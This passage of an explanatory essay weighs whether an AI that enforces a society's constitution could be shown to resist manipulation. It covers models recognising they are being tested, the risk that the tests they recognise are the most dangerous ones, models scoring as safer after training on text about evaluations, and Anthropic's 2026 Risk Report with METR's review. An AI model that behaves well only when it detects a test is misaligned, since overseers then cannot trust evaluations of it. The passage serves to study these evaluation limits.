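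A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Mythos 5.2 seems to have done in 43% of its audit transcripts. If an enforcer always resisted manipulation when it recognised a test, and the other 57% of tests were like real use, the upper bound would rise only from 3/n to about 5.3/n. The greater danger is that the tests it recognises might be the most dangerous ones, in which someone tries to get it to change the constitution. Those tests would then show almost nothing about how it would behave in a real case.

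Developers are trying to make tests more realistic, and Anthropic updated its automated auditing tool for this purpose in January 2026. The research round-up *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* covers evidence that replaying real conversations measures misbehaviour more accurately, and a finding that models score as safer on benchmarks after training on text about how evaluations work. An enforcer would probably learn from text that included centuries of writing about how people tested it. Replaying real petitions would help once the institution was running, but the founders would have none to replay before they handed over power.

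Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an idea of what developers can now show about the safety of their models. It draws on evidence including experience with earlier models, deliberately bad training and alignment tests. It concludes that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report is mostly about whether models have harmful goals of their own, not whether people can manipulate them.

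METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal version of the report.

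They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. Founders could not rely on that reason, because an AI that enforces values has to be capable of running a society.
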